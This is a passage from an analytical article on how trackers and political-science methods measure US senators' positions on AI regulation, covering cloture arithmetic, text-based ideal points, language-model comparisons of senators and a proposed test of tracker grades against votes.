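The gap between concern and formal support can be large. Many of the 42 senators on Amram's list might vote for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on AI testing, but it had only two cosponsors in June 2026.

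### Sympathisers counted as votes

Amram finds the number of concerned senators encouraging and thinks action by Congress in 2027 is achievable, especially if there is a visible AI accident or another event like Coxon's resignation. Amram recognises that President Trump is an obstacle but thinks he could change his position under public pressure.

Even if all 42 senators voted for the same bill, their votes alone would leave it 18 short of cloture. The bill could get more or fewer than 42 votes, because some listed senators could vote no and some unlisted senators could vote yes. Using the probabilities above, 28 of the 42 would vote yes, along with about 15 of the other 58. The total of 43 is close to 42 only by coincidence. A lobbyist who ignored the senators with low grades would miss about a third of the bill's supporters.

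If 28 senators on the list voted for the bill, it would need 32 of the other 58, or 55%, to reach 60 votes. The number of sympathisers therefore matters less than whether the bill can attract senators who have said little about AI risk.

Amram's grades for party leaders may matter more in 2027 than the total. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, has an A, while Schumer has a B. The majority leader largely decides which bills get floor time, so one who cares about AI safety could matter more than several extra sympathisers. But the grades reflect what the two senators have said, and Schumer could still be more willing than Van Hollen to give floor time to an AI bill.

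Trackers have one clear advantage, which is that they can cover legislators with little or no useful record. A newly elected senator has no votes or cosponsorships in Congress, so her campaign statements may be the only evidence. The same is true of the many House members whose only AI votes were on bills that almost everyone supported. For them, campaign statements are a weak indicator, but a better one than an item-response score that mostly reflects their party.

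### Estimating positions from language

Political scientists have their own methods for turning words into positions. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, start from the observation that liberals and conservatives describe the same subject differently. In debates on guns, for example, liberal senators more often mention "background checks" and conservatives more often mention "constitutional rights". Their model finds the topics in a collection of texts and estimates how word choice within each topic changes with the author's position. In simplified form, for a text on a single topic, the expected number of times an author uses a word is

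amount of text on the topic × neutral rate of the word × exp(xη)

Here x is the author's position and η is the word's political slant. Suppose "guardrails" has a slant of −0.5 in texts about AI. A senator at −1 would use it 1.65 times as often as a neutral author, and a senator at +1 would use it 0.61 times as often. Both senators would use a word with zero slant, perhaps "computer", at the same rate, so it wouldn't help estimate their positions.

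Vafa and colleagues applied the model to speeches and tweets by US senators. Without any information about votes or party membership, it separated the parties almost completely, and its estimates were highly correlated with those from roll calls. This is much stronger validation than the three AI trackers have. The model also applies the same rules to every author, and nobody has to decide what counts as "critical".

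But the validation covers only general left-right positions. The model gives each author one position across all topics, so what a senator says about health care and immigration would largely determine it. An analyst could use only texts about AI, but many members have written very little on the subject. The main difference in members' wording might also have little to do with regulation. Hawley and Blumenthal sponsor the same AI bills, but if one talks about families and faith and the other about consumer rights, the model could place them far apart.

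*Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) places each of 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters by members of Congress on a scale from far left to far right. The data end in 2022, before most of the debate on AI regulation.

Language models can also compare legislators directly. In 2023, Patrick Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare pairs of US senators, for example on which was more supportive of gun control, and combined the answers into a scale. This avoids a weakness of Roe's method, which required deciding what a score of 60 means. If the difference between two senators' positions is d, the usual model gives the higher one a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) of winning the comparison. The model therefore places a senator who wins 73% of comparisons with a colleague one unit above that colleague.

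The approach is less promising for AI, where the model's training data may contain little about many senators' positions. If the model relies on party instead, the result will mostly repeat the left-right scale. Giving it only senators' statements about AI, with names and parties removed, would help show how much of the result comes from the statements.

Helm, Chen and colleagues, in *Toward A Digital Twin of U.S. Congress*, use language models to imitate individual members. They give a model each member's past tweets, have it write new ones, and use the generated tweets to predict roll-call votes. But party alone predicts nearly all the votes on the five AI roll calls discussed earlier, so even a very accurate simulation could barely improve on it.

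Any method based on wording also assumes that the words come from the member or from staff who know her views. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker looks for members' text that AI helped write. If many offices use the same few AI models to draft speeches, members' wording may become more alike even if their views do not.

### Testing a tracker against votes

If the Senate votes on a safety bill in 2027, Amram's grades could be checked by comparing senators of the same party. Suppose 30 Democrats have an A or a B and 20 have a lower grade. If 27 of the 30 vote yes but only 10 of the 20 do, the grades contain information that party membership doesn't. If all 50 vote yes, the list of sympathisers will look accurate, but the vote won't show whether the grades measured anything beyond party.

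The same test would work for the categories in Mathur's database and for Roe's scores. The test requires grades saved before the vote, because Amram updates the site every week and senators often explain their votes in statements that a tracker would then include.
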